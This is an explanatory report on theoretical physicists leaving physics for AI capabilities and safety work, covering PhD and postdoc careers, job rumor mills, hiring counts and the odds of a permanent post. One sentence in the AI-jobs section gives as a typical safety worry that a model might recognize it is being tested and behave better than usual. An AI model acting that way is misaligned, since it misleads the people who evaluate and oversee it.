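# Why theoretical physicists moved into machine learning and AI safety, and how they fared

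## What does a career in theoretical physics look like, and which AI jobs do physicists take?

Theoretical physics is the branch of physics that uses mathematics and computation rather than instruments. Most theorists who stay in research work in universities and national laboratories. Since the mid-2010s, a number of them have left for companies and institutes that build or study artificial intelligence (AI). Some now work on making AI systems more capable, and others on preventing them from doing harm. They came mainly from particle physics, cosmology, and condensed matter physics (the study of solids and liquids).

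### What theorists do, and what they learn

High-energy theorists study elementary particles, the forces between them, and the nature of space and time. Their work ranges from string theory and quantum gravity, which experiments can hardly test yet, to phenomenology, which predicts what a particle collider or dark-matter detector should record. Cosmologists study the origin, contents and history of the universe. A theoretical cosmologist might calculate how faint ripples in the early universe grew into galaxies, then compare the result with maps of the sky. The two groups overlap a good deal. *The Postdoc Accord in Theoretical High Energy Physics* (Croon, Fox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 588 people in high-energy theory, 150 of whom listed cosmology among their subfields.

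Condensed-matter theorists study how large numbers of interacting particles form magnets, superconductors and glasses. Condensed matter is the largest subfield of physics. *Taking Census of Physics* (Battiston, Musciotto and colleagues, 2019) sorted 135,877 physicists by their publications between 1985 and 2015 and placed 46% in condensed matter, more than 62,000 people, against about 33,000 in high-energy physics. These totals include both theorists and experimenters, and one person could belong to several subfields. In the United States, 37% of new physics PhDs in the classes of 2017 and 2018 described their dissertation research as theoretical, according to *Trends in Physics PhDs* (2021), a survey report from the American Institute of Physics. Particle physics leaned towards theory and condensed matter towards experiment.

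Almost no realistic problem in physics has an exact solution, so all of these people learn to approximate. The standard method, perturbation theory, starts from a simpler problem that one can solve and adds corrections in powers of a small number *g*:

*A* = *A*₀ + *g* *A*₁ + *g*² *A*₂ + …

For the electromagnetic force, *g* is about 1/137, so the first few terms of the series give a very good answer. When *g* is large, the series fails and theorists need another method. Often they work out which details matter at the scale of interest and ignore the rest, as an engineer can describe flowing water without mentioning molecules. Theorists also get used to asking how a quantity changes as a system grows, and hoping the answer is a simple law.

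Statistical mechanics is the other main shared tool. It derives the behavior of a whole system from probabilities over the arrangements of its parts. At temperature *T*, an arrangement with energy *E* has a probability proportional to e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *k* is a constant of nature, and averaging over all arrangements gives quantities such as pressure or magnetization. The parts need not be atoms. Battiston and colleagues suggest that this makes it easier for condensed-matter physicists to take their tools to other disciplines, whereas high-energy physics ties people to large, long projects. The point about large projects fits the big detector collaborations better than it fits theorists, who mostly work in small groups. The census evidence on condensed-matter physicists is mixed. Some 42% of them worked only in that subfield, compared with 34% of high-energy physicists, yet condensed matter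 was also the main source of people who later moved into interdisciplinary work.

Computing skills vary more from person to person. Over half of the new PhDs in the AIP survey, which included experimenters, called computer simulation or modeling a major tool of their dissertation. Some high-energy theorists use supercomputers to simulate quarks on a grid of points. Cosmologists fit models with a few parameters to very large data sets, and have to judge whether an apparent signal could be noise or the result of a flaw in the instrument. A string theorist, however, can finish a PhD without writing much code.

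### From PhD to permanent job

In the United States, only a minority of physics graduates go on to a PhD in the subject. Those who do usually start graduate school soon after their first degree, take courses for a year or two and then do research under a supervisor. People who received physics doctorates in 2024 had taken a median of 6.3 years from the start of graduate school, and their median age was 29.6, according to *Physical sciences research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex and major field*, a table from NCSES, the federal statistics agency for science. In astronomy and astrophysics, where some cosmologists take their degrees, the medians were 6.0 years and an age of 29.4.

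After the PhD, anyone who wants to be a professor usually takes a postdoc, a fixed-term research job. *Career Paths for Physicists*, a leaflet from the US physics honor society Sigma Pi Sigma, reports that 55% of new PhDs who stay in the country accept a temporary position such as a postdoc within a year, while 43% accept a potentially permanent one, mostly in the private sector. These figures cover all kinds of physicists, and those for theorists may well differ.

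Candidates for postdocs in high-energy theory apply each autumn for jobs that begin the following autumn. Since 2007 most institutions have agreed not to demand an answer before a common date, which for many years was January 7. Croon and colleagues found that most offers went out about two weeks before that date and that acceptances clustered on the day itself. The jobs are short. Those listed in the Technical University of Munich's *Postdoc Positions 2026*, in areas from collider physics to dark matter, usually last two years. Someone who takes a two-year post therefore has to start applying again, often to other countries, about a year after arriving.

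The time between the PhD and a faculty job depends on the person and on luck. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Early Career Issues in Particle Physics*, puts the average for theorists at five to six years, using job-market data that physicists collect themselves. Added to the median age at the doctorate, that makes a new theory professor about 35, with two or perhaps three postdocs behind them. The average leaves out everyone who gave up, so it reveals little about how long people try. Bhattacharya, who works on collider experiments, took nearly a decade to get from a PhD at Brown University to an assistant professorship at Southern Methodist University, with postdocs at Northwestern University and the German laboratory DESY and then a fellowship at Wayne State University in between. *Snowmass Early Career* (2022) records that when young US particle physicists organized for Snowmass, their field's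 periodic planning exercise, they defined "early career" as lasting until roughly ten years after the PhD. Many who qualified but already had permanent jobs stayed away because they no longer considered themselves early-career.

At a US university, a permanent academic job usually begins as an assistant professorship on the "tenure track", with around six years of probation followed by a review for tenure. Tenure protects the holder from dismissal in all but extreme cases. Other systems have temporary posts between a postdoc and a permanent job. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, hires theorists into staff posts that are longer than a postdoc, lasting five years and normally extended for a sixth.

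### Rumor mills

It is hard to find out who gets these jobs. Government tables, such as the one from NCSES, treat physics as a single field and don't cover careers after the doctorate, and departments rarely publish their short lists. Physicists share this information on public websites called rumor mills, which list openings, short-listed candidates, offers and acceptances.

The first rumor mill came out of theoretical particle physics. According to Physics Today's *Rumor mills spread word on who's hot and who's hiring* (2007), John Terning and Michael Dugan started it in 1994, when both were postdocs at Boston University and fed up with the job market. Dugan had been a postdoc for ten years. They had a good idea of whom departments were interviewing from comparing notes with friends at Harvard and MIT, and they put it online. They wanted people outside Boston to have the same information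 and younger physicists to see the state of the market while they could still choose another career. Dugan left research a year later. Terning ran the site anonymously until 2001, when he got a faculty job at the University of California, Davis. By then the idea had spread to other fields and countries.

The format has barely changed. On December 2, 2026, the Theoretical Particle Physics Jobs Rumor Mill (2026) listed twelve openings for the following year. Eleven had no short list or offers posted, and one, at the University of Texas at Austin, showed an accepted offer. The page carried a disclaimer that the moderators could not guarantee any of the information.

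Such a page is nevertheless a main source on hiring, because the market is small enough for gossip to cover. The physicist Erich Poppitz used its entries to count US faculty hires by specialty for each year from 1994 to 2017, and physicists still argue over the counts, as 4gravitons' *Which String Theorists Are You Complaining About?* (2024) recounts. Faculty hires are probably the most trustworthy part of the record, since a new professor soon appears on the department's website, where anyone can check. But researchers do not always check even these. *The Leaky Pipeline for Postdocs* (2018), a study of how long astronomers wait for faculty jobs, treated every position under the "Tenure Track" heading of the astrophysics rumor mill as tenure-track without verifying it.

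Sorting people by specialty takes judgment. Poppitz counted nine high-energy theorists among the 2009 hires, two of them string theorists, and the blog post *Particle Theory Job Market* had to guess which two he meant. Postdoc entries are even less reliable. Croon and colleagues, who used 1,906 offers and 1,025 acceptances from 2018 to 2023, call those data "inherently incomplete" because some applicants never post and others post late. Condensed matter shared a rumor site with atomic physics and biophysics, and its anonymous moderator told Physics Today that he verified rumors when he could. No rumor mill tracks departures, so a theorist who takes a job at an AI company stops appearing, as does one who goes into finance or school teaching.

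### What the AI work consists of

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on a huge number of adjustable values, its parameters. Training means finding good values for them. For a language model, a program feeds in a stretch of text, the network computes a guess at what comes next, and the program measures how badly the guess missed. That measure is the loss, *L*. Calculus then shows which way to nudge each parameter (together written θ) to make the loss a little smaller:

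θ → θ − η∇*L*

Here ∇*L* is the slope of the loss and η sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this step an enormous number of times. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes the training text as the whole internet. Further training turns the text predictor into an assistant that can hold a conversation or carry out a task. The mathematics is familiar to physicists, who have spent years looking for the lowest point of functions of many variables.

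Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more able. For example, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, advertised for a *Staff Research Engineer, Discovery Team* to join a team whose goal is to build an "AI scientist" that can advance the frontier of science. AI safety research aims to make systems behave as intended and to prevent serious harm from them. A typical worry is that a model could recognize when it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained network. Nobody writes the network's rules by hand, so researchers work backwards from its millions or billions of parameters to what it computes. *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a 2026 advertisement from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes this as safety work, meant to catch bad behavior that tests from the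 outside would miss. The same understanding might also help someone build a stronger model, and the line between safety and capabilities is often blurred in this way.

A frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable general models, mostly hires technical people as research scientists or research engineers. Under the usual distinction, which the UK AISI advertisement draws, scientists propose and design experiments, analyze the results and write them up, while engineers build the software that lets the experiments run quickly and at scale. In practice the roles overlap. According to Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, the company's engineers do a lot of research, its researchers do a lot of engineering, and about half its technical staff had no earlier experience of machine learning. That half presumably includes many software engineers, so the figure doesn't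 show how many were physicists. Some of the work doesn't look like research. Another Anthropic advertisement, for example, is for someone to keep large models training smoothly and deal with incidents on some evenings and weekends.

A residency is a paid training post at an industrial lab, lasting up to a year, for people from other fields. OpenAI took its first residents in April 2022, for six months each. They worked on live projects instead of following a set curriculum, as in OpenAI's earlier training programs. The research track was for people with achievements in a field such as mathematics, physics or neuroscience. Lazarus (2025), in *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up*, reported from the company's own account that the program takes around 30 people a year and that nearly all who do well get a permanent offer. In *Residency 2026*, OpenAI says only that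 some residents "may be considered" for full-time roles.

Senior physicists can join a company as visiting scientists, working there for a limited time while keeping their professorships, so the move is easy to reverse.

Nonprofit groups and government bodies also employ safety researchers. One of the largest of these employers is UK AISI, which the British government launched in 2023 within its science and technology department. UK AISI's recruitment page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, advertises access to several frontier models before their release. Other people start on a grant, without an employer. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* lists, among the examples of applicants the funder would consider, a recent physics PhD who wants six months to work through a machine-learning curriculum and try some interpretability projects. Such a grant provides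 time and some income but doesn't guarantee a job afterward.

### Which moves count

The migration this report covers consists of theorists who made AI itself their work, in one of the jobs above or on a grant. Visiting scientists count only in part, because they have not left physics. Press accounts often use a broader definition. *这届AI大佬，都是学物理的* ("This Generation of AI Leaders All Studied Physics"; 周, 2026), a Chinese profile of Anthropic's founders, groups Jared Kaplan, who was a theoretical physicist, with Dario Amodei, who doesn't fit the definition used here because he studied physics but then did a PhD on neural circuits.

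The many physicists who use machine learning while staying in physics have not moved either. Machine learning is already central to data analysis at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main accelerator, and Bhattacharya saw a surge in particle-physics job advertisements asking for AI expertise in the 2024–2025 hiring season. Suvrat Raju, a theorist in Bengaluru who is still a professor of physics, has built a test of AI models from his colleagues' unpublished results, each representing about a day of an expert's work. Kagan-Kans reports that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90% of the problems.

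## How many physicists have moved into AI, and how does this compare with earlier exits?

Nobody appears to have counted all the physicists who have moved into AI. The evidence comes from surveys of new PhDs, remarks by company founders and journalists' lists of professors. These cover different groups, so adding them up would not give a total. For a rough sense of scale, one leading AI company had perhaps 30 to 40 physicists in 2023, while US universities award about 1,900 physics PhDs a year.

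### A census of physics that stops at its borders

The closest thing to a census is Battiston and colleagues' study of 135,877 physicists. They tracked movement between subfields by comparing the subject of each physicist's first paper with the subfields that best described their later career. Most physicists (63%) worked in two or more subfields. High-energy physicists mostly moved to neighboring subjects, such as nuclear physics and astrophysics, and nuclear physicists also moved into high-energy physics.

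Physicists who switched into high-energy, nuclear or condensed matter physics usually did so by their third or fourth year of research, and fewer than 10% wrote their first paper in the new subfield without a coauthor who already knew it. Those who moved into astrophysics or interdisciplinary work did so later, six or seven years in on average, and 26% wrote their first paper there without such a coauthor. So before AI became an option, physicists were already changing subject fairly late and without collaborators who knew the new one.

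The census can't show exits to AI, because it tracks people only through physics papers. A theorist who joins an AI company and publishes at machine-learning conferences, or stops publishing, disappears from the data just as a retired professor does. A paper outside the physics journals counted only if its citations looked like those of a physics paper. The data also end in 2015, when the move to AI had barely begun, and leave out anyone with fewer than five classified papers.

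Employment records would get around much of this. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publications to US Census data on employers for 42,000 AI researchers, but nobody seems to have done the same for physicists.

### What the surveys of new PhDs can count

Each winter the American Institute of Physics (AIP) surveys people who received a US physics PhD in the previous academic year. *Where do new PhDs work?* (Physics Today, 2020), by AIP's Patrick Mulvey, reports on the classes of 2017 and 2018. Of the graduates who stayed in the US, 44% had a "potentially permanent" job (one with no fixed end date). Almost three-quarters of these jobs were in the private sector, and almost three-quarters were outside physics and physics teaching.

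Mulvey divided the jobs into eleven fields, including computer software and data science but not AI. Someone training language models could reasonably have picked computer software, data science or "other STEM". No field accounted for more than 20% of the permanent jobs, so at most about 9% of the new PhDs who stayed in the United States went into data science. The number who went into AI research must have been much smaller.

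Software was a larger destination. Mulvey (2019) found in *Physics Doctorates* that software provided almost a quarter of the permanent jobs taken by the classes of 2015 and 2016, which together had 3,679 members. If we exclude the people who left the country and assume that the graduates AIP couldn't trace resembled the rest, roughly 150 new physics PhDs a year went into software of every kind.

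That estimate is less reliable than the size of the survey suggests. AIP obtained information on 44% of the graduates in the two classes, but about a third of it came from former advisors, whom AIP asked about graduates' sector of work but not their field. The figures on fields are therefore based on replies from less than 30% of the graduates.

The survey also misses some of the people most relevant to this question. About 25% of the foreign citizens and 10% of the US citizens in the classes of 2017 and 2018 had left the United States by the time of the survey, and AIP excluded them from the results. A new PhD who went straight to Google DeepMind in London would not appear. The survey doesn't follow people through their careers either, so a theorist who leaves for AI after two postdocs is counted once, as a postdoc. AIP collects information on dissertations, but Mulvey's figures on fields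 of employment combine theorists and experimenters.

*Who's Hiring Physics PhDs* (Mulvey, 2024) describes an AIP online tool for people who graduated during the language-model boom, covering the academic years 2019–20 to 2023–24. The tool lists employers, job titles and skills for each field. A listed company hired at least one new PhD, but the list doesn't show how many. A newer AIP chart, *Field of Employment for New Physics PhDs* (2026), also covers first jobs, so both leave out theorists who switch later.

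In its 2024 survey of recent graduates, AIP asked about their use of AI. According to APS News (2025), those with bachelor's degrees most often used AI tools at work to write and debug code, automate repetitive tasks, and analyze data. A physicist can do all of that in a job that doesn't involve building AI.

### Physicists at Anthropic, professors everywhere

The most specific numbers for an AI company come from Anthropic. Two of the seven researchers who left OpenAI to found it, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, had been theoretical physicists. McCandlish had worked on quantum gravity for a PhD at Stanford. 周 also counts Dario Amodei, so physicists made up 29% or 43% of the founders, depending on whether an undergraduate physics degree counts.

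The early staff came even more heavily from physics. 周 quotes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, as saying that two-thirds of the first 15 or so employees had physics PhDs, which would be about ten people. In August 2023 Dario Amodei put the number of physicists at perhaps 30 to 40. These are executives' recollections and estimates from interviews, and neither figure separates theorists from experimenters, but they probably show that the company employed dozens of physicists by then. That is a lot for a young company, but few compared with the roughly 150 new PhDs who went into software each year in the mid-2010s.

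Applying Anthropic's share of physicists to the whole AI industry would almost certainly overestimate the total. Dario Amodei has said that the founders already knew one another from physics, and the company had an internal "Physicist Pipeline" for recruiting people with strong quantitative skills and training them in machine learning.

The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (2026), in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* ("AI Speeds Up Science and Hollows Out Universities"), reports a rough tally by The Atlantic of at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. The article mentions physicists among the recruits, along with mathematicians, biologists and computer scientists, but gives no breakdown by discipline, so it doesn't show how many were physicists, let alone theorists. The tally also leaves out PhD students and postdocs, who could be far more numerous.

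Lists of names are more useful, but they are short and lean towards computer science. In July 2026, 张's article *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* ("Top US Professors Leave En Masse for OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Giants") described four recent moves that The Information had reported. It presents them as part of an exodus of computer scientists, though one of the four people had gone to Google DeepMind on leave. It names Maissam Barkeshli, who joined Anthropic, but doesn't give his field. Counting the physicists on such lists requires looking up each person. A July 2026 column in The Information mentioned the hiring of professors of computer science, economics and philosophy, but not physics.

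An older count is more clearly defined. The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* cites research by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, who found that 211 AI faculty left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, or about 14 a year. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded startups. The count includes only professors already in AI, so it would exclude a string theorist who left a physics department.

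Evidence about senior theorists who made the move therefore comes mostly from profiles of individuals, such as the Harvard Gazette (2026) article on Lupsasca, a black-hole theorist who approached OpenAI after its model quickly reproduced one of his best calculations. Unlike the surveys, profiles show whether someone is a theorist, but they aren't a representative sample because editors choose people with a good story.

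### The collider, the banks and data science

Physicists had left in large numbers before. In October 1993 the US Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator under construction in Texas. Many particle physicists had planned their careers around it. The first rumor mill appeared the next year.

Mulvey (2009), in *The Current Employment Situation for Graduate Degree Recipients by Discipline*, showed where physicists who finished their PhDs in different years were working in 2001:

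| Year of PhD | Industry | Academia | Government, nonprofits and hospitals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1981–1985 | 47% | 34% | 18% |
| 1986–1990 | 41% | 36% | 21% |
| 1991–1995 | 54% | 30% | 15% |
| 1996–2000 | 46% | 40% | 13% |

People who finished between 1991 and 1995 were the most likely to be in industry and the least likely to be in academia. This is only weak evidence that the collider's cancellation pushed them out, because the figures cover all of physics and most physicists had no connection with the collider. The early 1990s also brought a recession and cuts in defense spending after the Cold War. The comparison with the youngest group is a little unfair too, since many of its members were probably still postdocs in 2001 and so counted as academics.

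Some of the physicists in industry worked in finance, but the table groups banks with all other companies. Wall Street had been hiring physicists since the 1980s, partly to price options, which are contracts giving the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. The mathematics was familiar to physicists because a change of variables turns the standard equation for the price of an option into the equation for heat spreading along a metal bar. Finance kept attracting physicists after the technology companies arrived. In the classes of 2015 and 2016, business, finance and engineering together made up most of the nonphysics permanent jobs outside software.

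Data science became another common destination in the 2010s, but it is harder to separate from the move into AI because companies used the title for work ranging from business statistics to training neural networks. Mulvey's 2020 article lists it with software and engineering as a field where many of the new PhDs found work. One respondent still looking for a data-science job felt "unprepared to translate my skills to a corporate environment" and had few connections. Among respondents with permanent jobs in any field, 85% thought a physics PhD was an appropriate background, though 20% considered themselves underemployed.

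In AIP's data on first jobs, the shares of new physics PhDs taking postdocs and permanent jobs have tended to move in opposite directions since 1980. Mulvey and Pold (2019), in *Physics Doctorates*, report that the postdoc share fell from 67% in 2004 to 45% for the class of 2016. In the class of 2018, permanent jobs overtook postdocs by three percentage points, for the first time since the class of 2000.

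Both of those classes graduated into a strong economy, the earlier one at the end of the dot-com boom. More physicists probably go straight into permanent jobs when companies are hiring, and more take postdocs when they aren't. The latest rise in permanent jobs began with the class of 2010, years before the frontier labs were hiring many physicists, so AI can't have started it. AIP's *Initial Employment of Physics PhDs, 1980 through 2022* (2024) brings the series closer to the present. But the series covers first jobs of all kinds, so we would need other evidence to connect even a large jump after 2022 with AI.

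Many of these people had planned to go into industry from the start. When AIP asked the classes of 2015 and 2016 where they hoped to be working in ten years, 42% chose academia and 38% the private sector. Counting everyone in that 38% as forced out of physics would overstate how many had wanted to stay.

### Leaving after the first permanent job

Ten to 14 years after the degree, 45% of physicists with PhDs work in the private sector and 43% in academia, according to a Sigma Pi Sigma poster (2017). AIP's *First Job for Doctorate Physicists Tends to Set Course for Career* (2018) describes a survey of people who had received US physics PhDs in 1996, 1997, 2000 or 2001 and were in the country in 2011. They had rarely moved between broad sectors such as academia and industry, and had usually stayed in the one where they took their first job after any postdoc. Susan White, the study's lead author,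 said the data could not show why.

The survey had some weaknesses. AIP received replies from 1,544 of about 4,400 people, a response rate of 35%, although the press release gives 45%. Academics were slightly overrepresented because they were easier to find. All the respondents had made their early career choices well before AI companies began competing for physicists.

The result still helps show which recent moves are unusual. AIP counts from the first job after the postdoc, so a theorist who goes from a postdoc to an AI company does not break the pattern. Physicists had moved into banks and software companies at the same stage for decades. Giving up a permanent professorship for a company does break the pattern, as Kaplan did when he left physics at Johns Hopkins for AI. If many professors are now doing the same, that would differ from the earlier exits, but the press tallies are too mixed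 to show how many of them are physicists.

Some moves into AI would not count as a change of sector under AIP's broad categories, because the physicists were already in the private sector. 周 describes several physicists who were working together at a financial technology company in 2022 when they decided to apply AI to music. They went on to found the company Suno.

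## How scarce are permanent jobs in theoretical physics?

Permanent jobs in high-energy theory are scarce. Between the mid-1990s and 2013, universities and laboratories in the United States and Canada hired about 10 to 25 new people a year. A new PhD had roughly a one in ten chance of getting such a job in good years and one in sixteen in bad ones. People who took a postdoc and were willing to work in any country had better odds. These jobs were scarce long before AI companies hired physicists, so scarcity better explains why theorists leave physics than why they choose AI.

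### Hiring since the 1990s

Poppitz's counts from the rumor mill are the best record of hiring. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University and a longtime critic of string theory, summarizes them in *Particle Theory Job Market 2011* (Woit 2011). North American departments hired about 10 particle theorists a year in the 1990s and 20 to 25 a year from 2000 to 2007, but only 15 in 2008, 9 in 2009 and 14 in 2010. Woit gives the usual explanation, which is that universities expanded enormously in the 1960s and the professors who got tenure then began to retire around 2000. After 2008 the recession left universities with less money to replace them.

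In 2013 a contributor to *Sociology of Physics*, a thread on the website Physics Forums, combined Poppitz's counts with newer rumor-mill entries in a table of first-time faculty hires in the US and Canada. The table gives three-year averages up to 2010, and the percentages are calculated from its figures.

| Period | Hires a year | String theorists | String share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1999–2001 | 18 | 9 | 50% |
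| 2002–2004 | 24 | 8 | 33% |
| 2005–2007 | 23 | 6 | 26% |
| 2008–2010 | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| 2011 | 11 | 1 | 9% |
| 2012 | 12 | 1 | 8% |
| 2013 (preliminary) | 12 | 4 | 33% |

String theorists' share of jobs fell even while total hiring was growing. In 1999 they got more jobs than all other particle theorists combined, according to 4gravitons, but from the mid-2000s to 2017 their share ranged from a tenth to a quarter. The preliminary figure for 2013 is outside that range, perhaps because the contributor classified people differently. 4gravitons describes the string theory hiring of the late 1990s as a fad that followed a run of exciting results. Later hiring fads were for neutrinos and, more recently, gravitational waves, quantum computing and AI.

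Departments may have kept hiring mathematically minded theorists despite the decline. Poppitz decided for himself who counted as a string theorist, and sometimes split one person between two categories. Many people who attend the main string-theory conference work on problems that don't involve strings, and he may have counted them under general particle theory.

The totals are probably too low as well. In the comments on *Particle Theory Job Market*, the physicist Alexey Petrov said he counted 21 first-time hires on the rumor mill for 2001, where Poppitz had 19. Poppitz found an omission and changed his figure to 20. Petrov also knew of six jobs on the separate nuclear physics rumor page that had gone to people who could be called particle theorists, which would raise the 2001 total by 30%. Another commenter, Robert McNees, said that string theorists were finding good jobs, with time for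 research, at colleges that never appeared on the rumor mill. Poppitz replied that such jobs were very hard to track.

Poppitz's series stops in 2017, and nobody seems to have published a comparable count for later years. The Theoretical Particle Physics Jobs Rumor Mill listed twelve openings on December 2, 2026, which gives only a hint of the current level of hiring. Two of the twelve are at Chicago, one junior and one senior, and a senior job often goes to a professor from elsewhere. In 2001, by Petrov's count, 31 openings led to 21 first-time hires. At that rate, twelve openings would lead to about eight first-time hires, close to the 2009 low. But two of the listings had only just appeared, and more could follow. Mid-season pages have been misleading before. In both 2011 and 2012, Woit reported that no string theorist had yet received an offer, and in both years one eventually got a job.

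### What are the odds?

Suppose that *P* people finish a PhD in a subfield each year and departments hire *H* of them permanently. If both numbers stay roughly constant, a new PhD's chance of a permanent job is about

chance ≈ *H* / *P*

The yearly number of new PhDs in high-energy theory is harder to find than the number of hires. In *Survivor* (2008), a blog post about the same rumor-mill data, a physicist guesses that each of the world's top 50 departments produces three to five theory PhDs a year, which makes 150 to 250 in total. If the total is 200, the chance of being hired was 6% in 2011–2013, when there were 12 hires a year, and nearly 12% in 2005–2007, when there were 23. Woit put the odds at 1 in 10 in the comments on his post *Latest from the Rumor Mill* (2012).

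A different argument gives a similar answer without counting PhDs. If the number of professors isn't growing, each professor who supervises PhD students will on average train one replacement. Someone who supervises ten PhDs over a career will therefore have nine students who never supervise any of their own. Thomas Larsson made this argument under *Particle Theory Job Market* and didn't see how it could surprise anyone. The mathematician Peter Shor objected that teaching colleges and industrial laboratories also need people with physics PhDs, though they don't award the degree. He guessed that a professor could train at least three or four PhDs before there were too many. Shor's point is fair if the question is whether physicists can find suitable work, but much of that work isn't the research career that a student of quantum gravity had in mind.

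The simple ratio needs two corrections, and both improve the odds. First, 200 is an estimate for the whole world, while 12 counts only jobs in North America. *Survivor* notes that theorists with PhDs from Tokyo, Berlin and Moscow had won North American jobs, and theorists with North American PhDs also go abroad. Nobody seems to have a matching count for other countries. There is a small hint from 2009, when US hiring was at its lowest. Commenters on Woit's post named six string theorists who had just found faculty jobs, and four of them had gone to Europe. If the rest of the world offers as many jobs as North America, which is only an assumption, *H* doubles to 24.

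Second, many PhDs never apply for professorships. *Physics Doctorates Initial Employment* (Mulvey 2016) reports that about half of the physics PhDs in the classes of 2013 and 2014 took a postdoc. A theorist can hardly become a professor without one, so the other half were in effect no longer competing. The figure covers all of physics, and the share may differ for theorists.

| What we count | Jobs a year | PhDs a year | Chance |
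|---|---:|---:|---:|
| North American jobs, all new PhDs | 12 | 200 | 6% |
| Jobs worldwide, all new PhDs | 24 | 200 | 12% |
| Jobs worldwide, only PhDs who take a postdoc | 24 | 100 | 24% |

The last row could be too optimistic, because departments outside the top 50 also train theorists. The ratio also doesn't account for the years between finishing a PhD and being ready for a faculty job. Someone who finished a PhD in 2003, when departments were hiring over 20 people a year, would typically have been ready in 2008 or 2009.

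These averages hide large differences between universities. Over the 15 years that *Survivor* covers, 23 of the people hired had PhDs from Princeton, 18 from Harvard and 16 from Berkeley. These three universities trained about a fifth of everyone hired. UCLA, Boston University and the University of Pennsylvania each trained one. If a department produces three to five theory PhDs a year, Berkeley's 16 hires imply that each graduate had a 21% to 36% chance of being hired, and a single hire implies a chance of 1% or 2%. According to *Survivor*, the Berkeley professor Mahiko Suzuki, who had kept records, once shocked a group of students and postdocs by telling them that about one in four of the department's theory PhDs would get a permanent job.

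A tenure-track job isn't quite permanent, but Woit says most people who get one in the US go on to tenure, except at a few universities such as Harvard. Getting the job is usually harder than getting tenure. When a theorist retires, the department may not get the money for a replacement, or may prefer to hire in another field.

### The postdoc bottleneck

Postdocs are much easier to get than faculty jobs, so many people get stuck between the two. Croon and colleagues' data include 1,025 acceptances from 2018 to 2023, which imply that at least 170 to 200 people accepted a postdoc in high-energy theory each year. If North America still hires about a dozen new faculty members a year, postdoc acceptances outnumber those jobs by about 15 to one. Woit pointed out in early 2010 that eight people had already accepted postdocs in Princeton, at the university and the Institute for Advanced Study, while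 all of North America had hired only nine particle theorists as faculty the year before.

The ratio of 15 to one makes the odds look worse than they are, because most people accept more than one postdoc. If theorists hold two or three each, about 60 to 100 new people start a first postdoc each year. With 24 permanent jobs worldwide, each would have a 24% to 40% chance of getting one. The true figure is probably lower, since the data omit many acceptances. Still, the estimate is close enough to the 24% in the table to suggest that a theorist who starts a postdoc has perhaps a one-in-four chance of a permanent research job.

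*Postdoc Application Analysis* is a website about people who won postdocs in the more formal parts of high-energy theory between 2017 and 2020. Its author divided the offers into two rounds by the dates of their rumor-mill entries. Offers from before January 7, the common deadline at the time, are in the first round, and those from January 9 onward are in the second. For January 7 and 8, an acceptance or refusal counts as a late report from the first round, while a new offer counts as part of the second. There is a second round because strong candidates collect several offers and can accept only one. Croon and colleagues' data show almost two offers for every acceptance. Other candidates may have to wait until January to learn whether they still have a career in physics.

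The site also separates PhD students applying for a first postdoc from postdocs applying for another, which would be very useful for measuring the bottleneck. But the rumor mill doesn't record which group each applicant belongs to, so the author trained a statistical model to guess, and some of the guesses will be wrong. A bigger limitation is that the data include only successful applicants, so they can't show how many people applied and got nothing.

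Lists of former group members do include people who left. Poppitz, at the University of Toronto, keeps one called *The people in physics around me*. It names eight former postdocs who worked there between 2000 and 2018. Three became professors, in Britain, Brazil and the US, two joined the staff of US national laboratories, two went into finance, and one became a teacher. None of the eight is listed as working in AI. Five out of eight is much better than one in four, but eight people from one good group are not a representative sample.

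One commenter on Woit's 2010 post thought that the number of faculty jobs per postdoc mattered more than the number per PhD. Many students start a PhD with no plan to become professors. People who take a postdoc, however, commit themselves to the academic path, and leaving becomes more painful.

### Cosmology and condensed matter

Cosmologists compete partly for the same jobs. The rumor mill listed 12 hires for 2009, including three cosmologists whom Poppitz left out of his count of nine. Woit wrote that by 2012 offers were going almost entirely to cosmologists and phenomenologists. Cosmologists can also apply to astronomy departments, whose jobs appear on a separate rumor mill, but more of their competitors there seem to stay in research at first. According to Sigma Pi Sigma, about two-thirds of new astronomy PhDs in the US have a postdoc the winter after they graduate, compared with about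 half in physics. Those figures include observers and people who build instruments, so the odds for theoretical cosmologists are unclear.

Nobody appears to have made a count like Poppitz's for condensed-matter theory. The field is much larger, so it has more faculty jobs, but it also trains more PhDs. The main difference is probably outside universities. Companies that make chips, materials and quantum computers can use people who understand solids, whereas no company needs a specialist in quantum gravity. Consistent with this, *Physics Doctorates One Year After Degree* (Mulvey, 2016) found that the kind of first job new PhDs took varied with their dissertation subfield.

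If so, a condensed-matter theorist who doesn't become a professor has a better chance of staying in physics than a string theorist does. String theorists who leave the university usually have to leave physics too, so they might as well consider finance, software or AI.

### Funding, emigration and enrollment since 2025

The federal government has put new pressure on the US job market since early 2025. The Department of Energy (DOE) pays for about 85% of US particle physics, according to a presentation by two of its officials, Rameika and Mantica (2026). Its high-energy physics office has $1.235 billion for the 2026 fiscal year. About a third, $430.6 million, is for research, and the rest goes to building and running machines. Universities get about 30% of the research money, roughly $130 million, which theorists share with experimenters. The office supports 1,003 scientists with PhDs and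 448 graduate students. AIP reports that the department is merging the office with its nuclear physics office.

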